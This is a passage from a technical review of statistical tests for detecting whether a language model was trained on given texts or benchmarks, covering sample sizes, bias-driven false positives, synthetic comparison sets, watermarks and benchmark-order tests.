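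This decline is not visible in the final model, so a researcher with access only to that model could easily conclude that it had forgotten nothing. Over the first 90 per cent of the run, placing a document 1,000 updates later increased its effect at the end by only 0.00036 nats per token.

This is because the learning rate fell steadily to zero. Early documents changed the parameters more than late ones did, but were followed by much more training.

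| Position of the document | Peak effect (nats per token) | Share left at the end | Effect left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | 0.018 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | 0.018 |

The two influences almost cancel. The last group's learning rate was about a tenth of the first group's, but its peak was still about a quarter as high. The delay before the first checkpoint may explain some of this mismatch, if early documents lost more of their effect before anyone measured it. Documents at different positions also appeared alongside different parts of the training data, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that surrounding data from the effect of the learning rate.

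*Octen-WebGR* (2026) describes language models trained to produce the identifier of the web page that answers a search query. How much the models retained about a page depended on the sum of the learning rates over all later updates, rather than on the number of those updates.

The researchers measured the effect of the learning rate at the time of exposure by comparing two runs with the same examples in the same order and nearly the same total learning rate afterwards. Training on the examples at 79 per cent of the peak rate improved the model's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points at 35 per cent. The task is different from detecting training data, so the numbers don't transfer to a corpus-level test.

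The same work also helps explain why larger corpora weaken traces. When the number of pages rose from 8 million to 32 million, the models retained less about the first part of each page's identifier. This difference disappeared when the researchers compared pages that had equal amounts of training after them. In that experiment, a larger dataset weakened traces because more training followed, not because more pages had to share the model's capacity. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Hedderich, 2026) likewise attributes the forgetting of duplicated sequences in Pythia models to other, conflicting training influences.

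The cancellation in the twin experiment depends on the learning-rate schedule. With a constant rate, late documents would produce peaks as high as early ones, and less of each peak would fade by the end of training, so a newspaper whose articles came late would need fewer of them for a test. If the rate stayed high for most of the run and then fell sharply, articles that came shortly before the drop or early in it might be the easiest to detect.

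### After post-training

Most people use models that have gone through post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant. Banaei and colleagues post-trained both the new model and its twin with the official OLMo 2 recipe. It starts with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, then uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favour the better of two answers. Two rounds of reinforcement learning then reward answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. The last column below shows the result of applying the normal formula to the effect sizes.

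| Stage | Average contrast (nats per token) | Effect size for pairs | AUC | Pairs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | 0.0221 | 0.71 | 0.767 | 13 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.0155 | 0.65 | 0.731 | 15 |
| DPO | 0.0199 | 0.58 | 0.708 | 19 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0196 | 0.55 | 0.697 | 21 |

The full recipe reduced the average contrast to 89 per cent of its earlier value and raised the standard deviation from 0.0309 to 0.0355. These two changes contributed about equally to a smaller effect size, so a test needs about 60 per cent more pairs.

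Supervised fine-tuning reduced the contrast by 30 per cent, but it also made the contrast vary less between pairs, so the test lost little power. DPO restored much of the contrast but made it vary more, and the test lost more power.

Post-training also changed which documents carried the signal. The correlation between a pair's contrast before and after the full recipe was only 0.32. A corpus-level test can still work because it uses only the average contrast, but a document that stood out after mid-training may not stand out in the finished assistant.

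The average combines very different results across sources. For StackExchange posts, the AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.745, so a test without pairs would need about 14 posts per group instead of two or three. For Wikipedia pages missing from the training snapshot, it fell from 0.900 to 0.718, so the test would need 19 pages per group instead of four. The AUC for arXiv papers rose slightly, from 0.718 to 0.737. Short, formulaic text therefore lost most of its advantage.

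All these figures use a twin that received identical post-training, with the same data in the same order. An outsider's reference model would usually have different post-training or none, which would add noise. With the checkpoint from before mid-training as the reference, a test needed 87 pairs even before post-training. If post-training reduced that effect size in the same proportion, the test would need about 145.

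*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) found that models forget more during fine-tuning at a given learning rate if the developer lowered the rate at the end of pretraining. The finding concerns forgetting in general, not traces of particular texts, but it suggests that fine-tuning such a model at a high rate could remove more of the signal than the OLMo 2 recipe did.

Later training also makes small training sets harder to detect. *LexiMark* reports an AUC of 0.873 for detecting book passages on which a 410-million-parameter Pythia model had been further trained. Training the model on company emails afterwards lowered the AUC to 0.762, and training it on trivia questions instead lowered it to 0.821. A test would need about five passages per group before the later training, 12 after the emails and seven after the trivia questions. When the passages carried the synonym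 watermark, the AUC started at 0.970 and fell to 0.867 after the emails and 0.937 after the trivia questions. Watermarked passages were therefore about as detectable after the emails as ordinary passages were before any later training. The changes in AUC are more informative than its levels, because any unrelated difference between the member and non-member passages could raise the AUC at every stage.

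## Errors that grow with the number of documents

Every sample size so far assumes that suspect and held-out texts would have the same average score if the developer had not trained on the suspect ones. Chance differences between the two groups shrink as the tester adds documents, but a systematic difference stays the same size. With enough documents, the tester will detect that difference and mistake it for evidence of training.

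### The false-positive rate under bias

Suppose the newspaper's published articles are slightly easier to predict than its unpublished ones, perhaps because editors polished them. In matched pairs, the published article scores higher by b standard deviations on average, even under a model that trained on neither. The average of n pairs, in units of its own noise, then centres on b√n instead of zero. The newspaper still reports use above 1.645, so its false-positive rate is

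Φ(b√n − 1.645)

With no bias, the false positive rate of a one-sided test is the intended 5 per cent. With a bias of 0.1 standard deviations, it rises to 26 per cent for 100 pairs of documents and 94 per cent for 1,000.

| Bias b | 13 pairs | 100 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | 6% | 9% | 26% |
| 0.02 | 6% | 7% | 16% | 64% |
| 0.05 | 7% | 13% | 47% | over 99.9% |
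| 0.10 | 10% | 26% | 94% | over 99.9% |

If the documents are not paired, n/2 replaces n. With a bias of 0.1, the newspaper's test therefore has a false-positive rate of 26 per cent with 200 articles per side and 94 per cent with 2,000.

The formula for the false-positive rate is the formula for power with the bias b in place of the effect size d, because the test cannot distinguish a shift caused by training from any other shift. In a test with 80 per cent power, d√n is 2.486, so the false-positive rate is Φ(2.486·b/d − 1.645). Keeping this rate below 10 per cent requires a bias of less than about 15 per cent of the effect. For the newspaper, where d is 0.25, the limit is 0.04 standard deviations. Detecting a bias that small with 80 per cent power would take about 47 times as many texts as the test itself, and none of them could have been used in training.

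The weaker the signal, the more closely the suspect and held-out texts must match in average difficulty. In the twin experiment, one exposure raised the average log-probability by 0.022 nats per token. A tester relying on mean loss would therefore need the two sets' average difficulty to match within about 0.003 nats per token, even though individual documents differ by roughly 0.3.

Demanding a smaller p-value gives little protection against these errors. In *Self-Comparison for Dataset-Level Membership Inference in Large (Vision-)Language Models*, Ren, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) proved that whenever two groups have different means, the p-value shrinks exponentially with the number of texts. For pairs with a bias of b, it falls roughly as e^(−b²n/2), where n is the number of pairs, so a bias of 0.1 typically gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹² with 5,000 pairs. They demonstrated this on a Pythia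 model with 12 billion parameters, using 2024 web pages as the suspect set and 2024 BBC news as the held-out set. The model predates both sets, so it was trained on neither, but the p-value was still very low and kept falling as the sample grew.

Bias can also hide training. If the unpublished articles were 0.1 standard deviations easier than the published ones, the power of the newspaper's test would fall from 80 to 44 per cent. If the bias exceeded the training effect, adding articles would push the power towards zero.

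### Separating the texts without the model

Evaluations of membership inference show how easily two sets of text can differ. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tried to separate members from non-members in eight published test sets without querying any language model. They looked for dates in the text, trained a classifier on word counts, and searched for short phrases much more common among members. On every set, one of these three simple techniques did better than the best published attack. The table shows five of the eight sets.

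| Test set | Measure | Best published attack | Without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, February against March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The early Min-K% results used WikiMIA, a set of old and new Wikipedia articles. BookMIA consists of passages from books that GPT-3 had memorised and passages from books first published in 2023 or later. Part of a word-count classifier's AUC on BookMIA came from author-specific features such as character names, but the classifier still reached 0.803 when no author appeared in both its training and test data.

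These test sets cannot be used to establish whether the attacks detect anything about training, because an attack's score could have come from differences in dates and topics.

The last row matters most for corpus-level tests, because the researchers had tried to remove the problem by using adjacent months. Topics had still changed. Papers from March were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a formatting term used for submissions to a computer-vision conference. A word list flagged 2.7 per cent of the February papers and 1 per cent of the March ones, which is useless for judging a single paper. But counting the flagged papers would be enough to tell the two groups apart with 80 per cent power, using only about 770 papers from each month.

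A difference in wording biases a corpus-level test only if it affects the scores, and many differences barely affect them. But the regression in dataset inference will use any difference that does affect them.

*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* seems to show that dataset inference can give a false positive even with a random split. The researchers collected 1,400 blog posts by one author, shuffled them, and fine-tuned a small Pythia model on 450. They applied dataset inference to two groups of the remaining posts. The model had trained on neither group, but the p-value was 0.002 with five passages per post and below 0.001 with ten or more. A classifier given only the text barely separated the groups (AUC 0.52 to 0.59).

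The paper attributes the result to a small distribution shift, since each post has its own subject, but shuffling rules out a systematic difference between the groups. A more likely cause is that the test treated passages from the same post as independent, which makes chance differences between posts look significant. If passages from one post fell into both the fitting and the testing halves, the regression could also have learned to recognise individual posts. A tester can fix both problems by keeping each post in one half and counting it as a single observation. There is no similar fix for comparing published and unpublished articles, which differ for reasons other than chance.

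### Documents that gain without being used

The gain measured in the twin experiment already subtracts each document's difficulty, but it can still be misleading because the held-out documents gained too. Banaei and colleagues measured an average gain for held-out documents of 0.0421 nats per token for arXiv papers, 0.0107 for Wikipedia pages and 0.0066 for StackExchange posts. Being in the training data added only 0.0232 nats per token to an arXiv paper's gain. An arXiv paper therefore gained more from the other inserted documents, most of them probably arXiv papers, than from its own inclusion.

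Most of the inserted tokens came from arXiv, which probably explains why arXiv gained most. Among the smaller sources, more tokens did not always lead to a larger gain. Edited Wikipedia pages supplied more tokens than ordinary ones, but comparable unused pages gained less.

The choice of comparison text can therefore determine the test's result. Banaei and colleagues compared collections of 13 arXiv papers with StackExchange posts, none of which the model had trained on. In more than 99.9 per cent of trials, the test wrongly reported that the model had trained on the papers. Thirteen is also the number of matched pairs that gives the test 80 per cent power, so the error was almost certain even with a sample small enough to seem cautious.

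The standardized ratio has the same problem, although it resembles a standard test statistic. It divides a document's gain by its token-level noise. The ratio exceeded 2.33 for 48 per cent of the held-out documents, whereas a tester who treated it as a bell curve centred on zero might expect 1 per cent. The average across all held-out documents was 3.2, because the calculation accounts for noise between tokens but not for what the model learned from similar documents.

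In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble members. They describe a case in which an auditor accuses a developer before a judge, and the developer discredits the auditor by showing how often the attack wrongly flags such non-members. They argue that membership inference can identify a group of similar examples that the model has memorised, but not which of them it trained on. The newspaper faces the same objection if the developer trained on rival papers' reports of the same events.

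### Whether the false-positive rate can be known

The strongest criticism goes beyond badly chosen comparison sets. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody can bound the false-positive rate of such a test on a commercial model. This rate is the chance that the test would flag the developer's model if the developer had removed the disputed texts and trained it in the same way on everything else. Measuring it directly requires training many such models, but an outsider does not know the rest of the data or the training procedure, and could seldom afford the computing.

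Testers usually estimate how often a test makes false accusations by running it on other texts that they know the developer did not use. This shows how often the test flags unused texts for one model, but the chance of a false accusation depends on how the result for the disputed text would vary across all the models that could have been trained without it. In an extreme example from Zhang and colleagues, a model that never trained on the disputed text has a loss of 0 or 1 on it, depending on a coin flip during training, and always has a loss of 1 on other unused texts. A test that reports use when the loss is below 0.5 would never flag the other texts, so it would appear to make no mistakes, but it would wrongly accuse the developer half the time.

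This objection is weaker for collections, because independent fluctuations in different texts cancel out. For example, changing the seed of OLMo 2's mid-training run barely changed the average score of unused documents. But that average may also depend on what other data the developer chose, which an outsider does not know.

Another objection is that comparison texts written after the model's cut-off date differ from earlier texts in topic and vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues accept that careful selection can reduce the difference, for example by comparing papers from just before and just after the cut-off. But the result covers only a small part of the data, and the test has little power.

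Unpublished drafts avoid the problem of dates, but publishing an article can add related text to the rest of the training data. The quotations discussed earlier, as well as summaries and replies, can make published articles more predictable than drafts. Matching the two groups perfectly at the time of writing would not prevent this, because the difference arises later.

Defenders of dataset inference have responded by changing the comparison set. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, co-written by Pratyush Maini, who also worked on the original dataset inference paper for language models, accepts that suitable held-out text is rare and that a slight mismatch can produce false accusations, but argues that a tester can generate a held-out set from the disputed texts and correct for the remaining difference. Banaei and colleagues offer a more limited defence. They consider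 a few dozen documents good support for a claim about a collection, provided that the tester has comparable unused text and a close reference model.

Neither response fully answers the point about publication. A famous sentence that others have quoted will be more predictable than a machine-written substitute, whether or not the developer used the original article. These tests therefore cannot guarantee a false-positive rate without assumptions about the size of the bias, although the bias may not always be large. Owners can avoid the problem by randomising part of their text before publishing it, but it is too late to do this for the newspaper's existing archive.

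### Leaving a margin for bias

A tester who cannot eliminate bias can assume an upper limit, B, and report use only when the difference is larger than B and chance together would explain. As long as the true bias is no larger than B, the false-positive rate stays at or below 5 per cent however many texts the test includes. The price is a larger sample:

n per group = 12.37 / (d − B)²

With a d of 0.25, the newspaper needs 198 articles per side if it assumes no bias, 550 if it allows for a bias of 0.1, and 4,950 if it allows for 0.2. If the bias it allows for is at least as large as d, no number of articles gives useful power.

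The newspaper could instead estimate the bias and subtract it, but the estimate has its own error. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) describes a test that trains a simple classifier on a model's internal activations to separate benchmark questions from comparison questions. To estimate how much of the separation comes from ordinary differences in wording, the test splits the comparison questions into two groups that differ in wording and measures how well the classifier separates them. Braun found that the error in this estimate was larger than the noise in the test itself.

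Across repeated random splits, the correction varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the test statistic varied by chance. The only apparently significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 once Braun included that variation. The ratio comes from four audits of deliberately contaminated models and may differ elsewhere, but in any audit, adding suspect texts does not make an estimate of the bias more precise if the estimate comes from other texts.

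### Generating the held-out set

The synthetic approach tries to make suspect and held-out texts that share everything except possible membership. The procedure has these steps:

1. Cut the disputed documents into passages of at most 64 tokens, shuffle them, and divide them into two sets.
2. Fine-tune a generator, in this case an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, on the first set.
3. Split each passage in the second set into a beginning and an ending, and have the generator write a new ending. The real endings become the suspect set and the generated endings become the held-out set.
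4. Train one classifier to separate real from generated endings using only the text. Train another that also uses membership scores from the model under investigation.
5. Test whether the scores improve the separation.

Short passages and a specially trained generator both matter. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to paraphrase the texts instead, a small classifier separated originals from paraphrases with an AUC of 0.99, partly because GPT-4 overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover". With generated endings, the AUC fell to 0.52.

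The last step corrects for the difference that remains. Each classifier outputs a probability that an ending is generated. Let g_text be the text-only classifier's average probability for generated endings minus its average for real ones, and let g_comb be the same difference for the classifier that also uses the scores. The texts are classed as training data if g_comb is significantly larger than g_text. For example, if g_text is 0.06 and g_comb is 0.12, adding the scores doubles the separation. Without this calibration, the p-value was below 0.001 whether or not the model had trained on the texts.

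The researchers also force every score's weight to be positive. Generated text is usually easier to predict than human writing, whereas training on the real endings would make those endings easier to predict. Without the constraint, the regression could give a score a negative weight and count the difference between generated and human text as evidence of membership.

On a Pythia model with a billion parameters, the p-value was below 0.05 for all 16 subsets of the Pile when the model had trained on the texts, and above 0.05 for all 16 when it had not. Four of the unused sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, although the paper's text describes all of them as above 0.1. A valid test would produce one or two p-values below 0.1 by chance, so four are only weak evidence of a problem with the test.

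The calibration works only if the text-only classifier captures every difference between real and generated text. The researchers chose a small two-layer classifier because larger ones overfitted. A language model's own probabilities can be used to identify machine-written text, so the scores might improve the separation even if the model never trained on the disputed text. On the four unused sets with the lowest p-values, adding the scores raised the AUC by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points, which is consistent with this effect.

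### Comparing a text with its paraphrase

Ren and colleagues avoid comparing suspect and held-out texts directly. They cut each suspect text to about 150 tokens, keep the first half, and have a language model paraphrase the second. They then measure how much the paraphrase increases the average loss on the second half. The increase should be larger if the model trained on the original, because the first half should then make the original wording more probable. Paraphrasing the whole text produced a much smaller change.

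Paraphrasing also changes the model's loss on texts it has never seen. Ren and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure on an auxiliary set of unused text, which need not resemble the suspect set. They calculate the p-value for increasingly large samples of each set and plot its logarithm against sample size. They conclude that the model was trained on the suspect set if that set's line falls more steeply than the auxiliary line by at least 0.01 per text and ends at least 10 units lower.

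The slope requirement leaves a margin for bias. If the auxiliary line is flat and the logarithms are natural, a slope of −0.01 corresponds to a shift of about 0.2 standard deviations. A smaller shift should not produce a positive verdict, however many texts the tester adds, so the method should also miss any training effect below that size.

With 500 texts per set, the method detected 97 per cent of the member sets on Pythia and GPT-Neo models, and over 99 per cent of its positive verdicts were correct. Dataset inference, given the same mismatched comparison text, gave a positive verdict every time. But the members came from the Pile, while the non-members were web pages from 2024 or captions from a *New Yorker* cartoon contest. Paraphrasing may reduce predictability more in some kinds of text than in others, for example where technical terms have no good synonym. The method assumes that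 paraphrasing affects the two sets equally, instead of assuming that they are equally predictable, and this experiment cannot test that.

The number of trials also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Ren and colleagues drew 100 sets of 500 texts from each source, but some sources may have had only about 900 texts. Most sets from such a source would overlap heavily, so the 100 results would provide little more evidence than a single result.

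### Fine-tuning the model again

Some developers do not reveal token probabilities but let customers fine-tune their models. The CatShift method in *Hey, That's My Data!* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this fine-tuning access. The tester asks the model to complete passages from the suspect set, fine-tunes it on other passages from the same set, and asks for the completions again. The tester then repeats the process with passages known not to be in the training data and compares how much the completions changed. Xiong and colleagues expect larger changes for the suspect set if the model was trained on it, because fine-tuning should reactivate patterns the model already learned.

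The method was tested on all 22 subsets of the Pile, with 600 passages for fine-tuning and about 1,000 for the comparison. For a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, p-values separated sets used in training from unused sets with an AUC of 0.979. At a p-value cut-off of 0.1, the method produced no false positives but missed seven of the 22 sets used in training. Detection on GPT-3.5 cost about $156 per dataset.

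CatShift works without token probabilities, but it still needs comparable text that the model was not trained on. In the Pile experiment, that text came from the validation part of the same subset, so the experiment did not test the method on mismatched text. The final step is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which can respond to any difference between two distributions and becomes more sensitive to small differences as the sample grows. For GPT-3.5, the p-value was 0.00006 for member books and 0.711 for non-member books. This evidence is weaker because both groups came from BookMIA, where Das and colleagues could largely separate members from non-members by word counts alone.

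A tester with enough computing power can avoid using a held-out set. The method in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* fine-tunes several local models on the disputed dataset, keeps copies without that fine-tuning, and checks which group's answers are more like the suspect model's. Every model answers the same prompts, so differences between the disputed dataset and a held-out set cannot affect the comparison. However, a suspect model that learned from a similar dataset might also resemble the fine-tuned group.

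### An audit of three methods

Zarzecki and colleagues tested how such methods perform outside the conditions their designers chose. Their June 2026 audit covered 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters, including Pythia, OLMo 2, and medical and Polish models. It compared dataset inference, the synthetic held-out method, and CoDeC, which places another example from the same dataset before each text and measures how often this makes the text less probable. Extra examples usually help a model predict unfamiliar data, so CoDeC treats a high share of texts that became less probable as a sign of training.

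Overall, 201 of the 335 verdicts were correct. A tester who always answered "not used" would have been right in 220 cases, because the model had not trained on the text in those cases.

Dataset inference was right in 105 of 144 cases. It detected 23 of the 48 cases in which the model had used the suspect set, and it raised 14 false alarms. All 14 were among the 24 cases in which the suspect set was a dataset's training portion that the model had not used, so the false-positive rate for those cases was 58 per cent instead of the intended 10. They were for two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, at all three sizes of OLMo 2, and for a set of Polish preference data on all eight models that had not trained on it. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that training and test portions can differ in difficulty, style or construction. A fixed difference between the portions would explain why the same datasets produced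 false alarms on several models.

The method also missed real training in the Common Crawl failures mentioned earlier, where the p-value was at least 0.95 for every Pythia model. The audit used a simpler version than the original, with four scores instead of 52 and only 250 texts per side to fit the weights, which may have reduced its power. This version still detected training on the other three Pile subsets at every size.

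Synthetic held-out sets failed when the auditors had only 2,000 documents from each subset. The generator was so weak that a classifier could separate real from generated text with an AUC between 0.79 and 0.90. Only 12 of 32 verdicts on the Pile were correct. The test missed every case of training and raised false alarms on unused HackerNews text for all four models. Text length may have contributed, because the auditors generated endings of 128 tokens, whereas the original method limits whole passages to 64.

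The original researchers' generated text came from a generator trained on nearly all of each subset. Using that text lowered the AUC to between 0.51 and 0.57 and raised the number of correct verdicts to 23. The method still failed to detect training on Common Crawl and StackExchange. It can therefore require far more text to build the comparison set than to run the final test, which is a serious obstacle for the owner of a small benchmark.

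CoDeC was right in 71 of 144 cases, with inconclusive results counted as wrong. On the Pile, it gave almost the same high scores to the models' training text and to unseen text from the same source. It can distinguish broad kinds of data, but not the used and unused parts of one dataset.

The auditors also applied dataset inference to models whose training data are not public. It flagged the training portion of the GSM8K mathematics problems for the Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 families but not for Google's Gemma 3. Comparing models on the same dataset is safer than interpreting a single result, because the difference between the training and test portions is the same for every model. Zarzecki and colleagues infer that Gemma 3 was probably not trained on those problems. This assumes that the test would have detected such training and that all the models respond similarly to differences between the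 two portions.

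## Tests with a false-positive rate fixed in advance

An owner can fix a test's false-positive rate by making a random choice before publishing a text. Suppose the newspaper generates a thousand random strings of characters, draws one, and adds it to all its new articles. If a model did not train on those articles, its losses do not depend on which string the newspaper drew. A test that flags the model when the drawn string is among the ten with the lowest loss therefore has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, whatever else the model trained on. Even Zhang and colleagues, who criticise ordinary tests on commercial models, accept tests of this kind as sound.

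### Random strings as watermarks

Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Before publication, draw a secret random string and append it to every document in the collection. A website can hide the string in the code of its pages.
2. Compute the suspect model's mean loss on the string.
3. Draw k other strings in the same way and compute the mean loss on each.
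4. Count the strings from step 3 whose loss is no higher than that of the real one. If there are b of them, the p-value is (b + 1)/(k + 1).

(Wei and colleagues use the plain share b/k. Adding 1 to both numbers keeps the false-positive rate at or below the cut-off when k is small.)

With 999 comparison strings, the p-value cannot fall below 0.001. To compare stronger results, Wei and colleagues use a z-score:

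z = (T − μ₀) / σ₀

Here T is the loss on the real string, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the losses on the comparison strings. If the comparison losses average 5.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the real string has a loss of 4.7, then z is −3. The one-sided p-value is about 0.001 if the comparison losses follow a bell curve.

Every marked document contains the same string, so the documents act as copies of one text. In the twin experiment, the effect of training grew in proportion to the number of copies. If the same holds for a random string, marking 100 documents makes the effect 100 times as large, whereas pooling 100 unmarked documents improves the signal-to-noise ratio only tenfold.

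Marking more documents strengthens the test only until the model has memorised the string. In models with 70 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens, marking more than about 200 documents added little. After that, the test's strength depended on the length of the string. Averaging over more characters reduces the noise, so an 80-character string should have about half the noise of a 20-character one.

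Because of this ceiling, partial use weakens the test less. If the newspaper marks 400 articles and the developer uses half of them, the model still trains on the string 200 times, which worked nearly as well as 400 in those small models. A test that averages over unmarked articles would need four times as many articles to make up for the unused half.

Wei and colleagues also tried an invisible watermark that replaces some letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin one. In the stronger version, the owner randomly chooses replacements for each distinct word and uses them throughout the collection. This version was about as strong as a random 20-character string, but it weakened when several owners used the method at once. The model learned more of the altered spellings from each owner's documents, which lowered its loss on the comparison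 versions too. Random strings hardly interfered with each other, because there are far too many possible strings for a model to learn a useful share of them.

### Larger corpora, larger models and hashes

To measure dilution, Wei and colleagues put an 80-character watermark string in 256 documents and increased the training corpus to as much as 12 billion tokens. As the corpus grew, a 70-million-parameter model's loss on the string rose and the test became weaker, but a 410-million-parameter model's loss barely changed. The watermark also remained strong when they increased the model and the corpus together, by up to six times.

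Commercial models are far larger, so Wei and colleagues looked for strings that already resembled watermarks, and chose hashes. A hash is a fixed-length code that a program computes from a file, and a good hash function produces codes that look random. Programmers often paste hashes into questions on StackExchange, which is in the training data of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. The researchers compared BLOOM's loss on frequent hashes with its loss on random codes of the same length.

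They estimated that detection is reliable for hashes that occurred at least 90 times in the training data, using a z-score threshold of −2. The longest hashes, with 128 characters, were the easiest to detect. One of them had a z-score below −10 after only 12 occurrences, while 32-character hashes gave strong results only above 100 occurrences. Two long hashes with many occurrences had weak scores because most of their copies were in a single document, so they appeared in few separate training updates. Spreading a string over many documents should therefore make it easier to detect than repeating it in one.

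The figure of 90 comes from a plot of existing hashes, not from a measurement of when the test reaches 80 per cent power. It also depends on the model, since a 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM had memorised only the most frequent hashes.

BLOOM's main training corpus has 341 billion tokens, so if detection depends on frequency relative to corpus size, 90 occurrences there correspond to about 4,000 in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. A large newspaper could mark that many articles within a few months or years, and it would not need comparable unpublished articles. This estimate applies only if the developer's filters leave the string in. A filter that deletes any long passage repeated across many pages would remove it.

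### The order of a benchmark

A published benchmark is usually a file with its questions in a fixed order. If the publisher shuffled the questions before release, they are exchangeable: every order was equally likely. A model that never trained on the file should not assign systematically higher probability to the published order than to others.

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, built a test on this principle. The simplest version ranks the probability of the whole file among its probabilities in many shuffled orders. To get very small p-values with less computation, they also developed a sharded version:

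1. Divide the file into r groups of neighbouring questions, called shards.
2. For each shard, compute the log-probability of the questions in their published order.
3. Shuffle the questions within the shard many times and average the log-probabilities of the shuffled versions.
4. Subtract the average in step 3 from the value in step 2 to get a difference sᵢ for each shard.
5. Use a one-sided t-test to decide whether the r differences average more than zero.

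The false-positive rate of the sharded version is approximate because the proof assumes independent questions and a large sample. The ranking version assumes only exchangeability.

To measure power, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of Wikipedia text and ten benchmarks, most of them cut to about 1,000 questions. They used 50 shards.

| Copies in the training data | Benchmarks | p-values of the sharded test |
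|---|---|---|
| 1 | BoolQ, HellaSwag, OpenbookQA | 0.16, 0.48, 0.46 |
| 10 | MNLI, TruthfulQA, Natural Questions | 2 × 10⁻¹¹, 3 × 10⁻¹³, about 10⁻³⁸ |
| 50 or 100 | PIQA and three parts of MMLU | all about 10⁻³⁸ |

In another experiment with one to seven copies, the test was never reliable at one copy. It detected some benchmarks at two copies, and the threshold for detection was around four.

The sample-size formula gives similar results if each shard counts as one observation. The p-value for MNLI corresponds to an effect size of about 1.2 per shard of 20 questions. If the effect is proportional to the number of copies, 50 shards give a power of 96 per cent with four copies, 52 per cent with two and 21 per cent with one. Detecting a single copy with 80 per cent power would take about 430 shards, or 8,600 questions. These figures would differ for other benchmarks, since MNLI had the weakest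 result of the three benchmarks with ten copies.

The test is weak when the training data contains only one copy of the file, because it uses only a small part of what the model learned. Shuffling changes the order of the questions but not their wording, so the comparison cancels most of what the model learned about the wording and leaves what it learned about the order. The test therefore has power only if the developer kept the file in order and trained the model on neighbouring questions together.

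A file that was never properly shuffled can cause a false positive. On 14 of MMLU's 57 files, the test gave a positive result for GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, or for a model trained only on biomedical papers. Some files may contain numbered questions or have near-duplicates next to each other, which would lead any model to assign the published order a higher probability. Oren and colleagues recommend that publishers shuffle their benchmarks and state that they did.

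They also ran the test on five public models and eight benchmarks. The smallest of the 38 p-values they report was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on the ARC-Easy science questions. Keeping the overall false-positive rate at 5 per cent across 38 tests requires a cut-off of 0.0013 for each, so this result is only just significant. The other results make it unlikely that the models trained on many copies of these files, but they are weak evidence against a single copy.

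### Watermarked rephrasings

Randomly choosing the wording of each question changes the text of the questions, so the test can work even if the training data contains only one copy. In *STAMP Your Content* by Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), a language model rephrases each document several times. The owner publishes one version, chosen at random, and keeps the others private. If a model trained on the published versions, its loss on them should be lower than its average loss on the private versions of the same documents.

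Each version carries a watermark from a different secret key. At each step of the rephrasing, the program uses the key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, then makes green tokens slightly more likely. The published and private versions come from the same process and differ only in their keys, so the test avoids comparing human writing with machine writing.

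Rastogi and colleagues continued training a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on 6.7 billion tokens that included four benchmarks, rephrased with a watermark, once each. The p-values ranged from 7 × 10⁻⁶ to 7 × 10⁻⁴, although scores for single questions had AUCs of about 0.5. Rephrasing without the watermark gave p-values between 0.001 and 0.02. About 600 questions were enough for a p-value near 0.001, which implies that roughly 400 would give 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent cut-off. For paper abstracts, 500 gave a p-value of 3 × 10⁻¹², which implies that about 60 would give the same power at the same cut-off.

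These numbers may be too favourable, because the test's false-positive rate can exceed the level set in advance. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) applied the test to models that had not trained on the texts, using 1,000 random sets of keys. On MMLU, the false-positive rate reached 15.8 per cent instead of the intended 5 per cent. The t-test treats the documents as independent, but a key may happen to favour words to which a model already assigns high probability, which shifts all the documents' scores together. The original method also limits extreme values before the t-test, which raised the false-positive rate further.

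An owner could fix this by randomly choosing which version to publish, separately for each document. The tester would then compare the measured difference with the differences that other random choices would have produced. As with the random strings, the false-positive rate would follow from the random choices themselves.

*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) describes another way to use green lists that needs only one rephrased version. The tester gives the suspect model the published questions and counts how often its most likely next token is green. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, a model that was not trained on the questions should produce a green token about half the time. For s green tokens out of N, the p-value is the probability of at least s heads in N tosses of a fair coin. Detecting a rise in the share of green tokens from 50 to 51 per cent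 with 80 per cent power takes about 15,500 tokens.

Huang and colleagues tried this method on models fine-tuned on 1,000 benchmark questions. The typical p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but between 0.02 and 0.16 for one with 3 billion parameters.

### A mark in what the model writes

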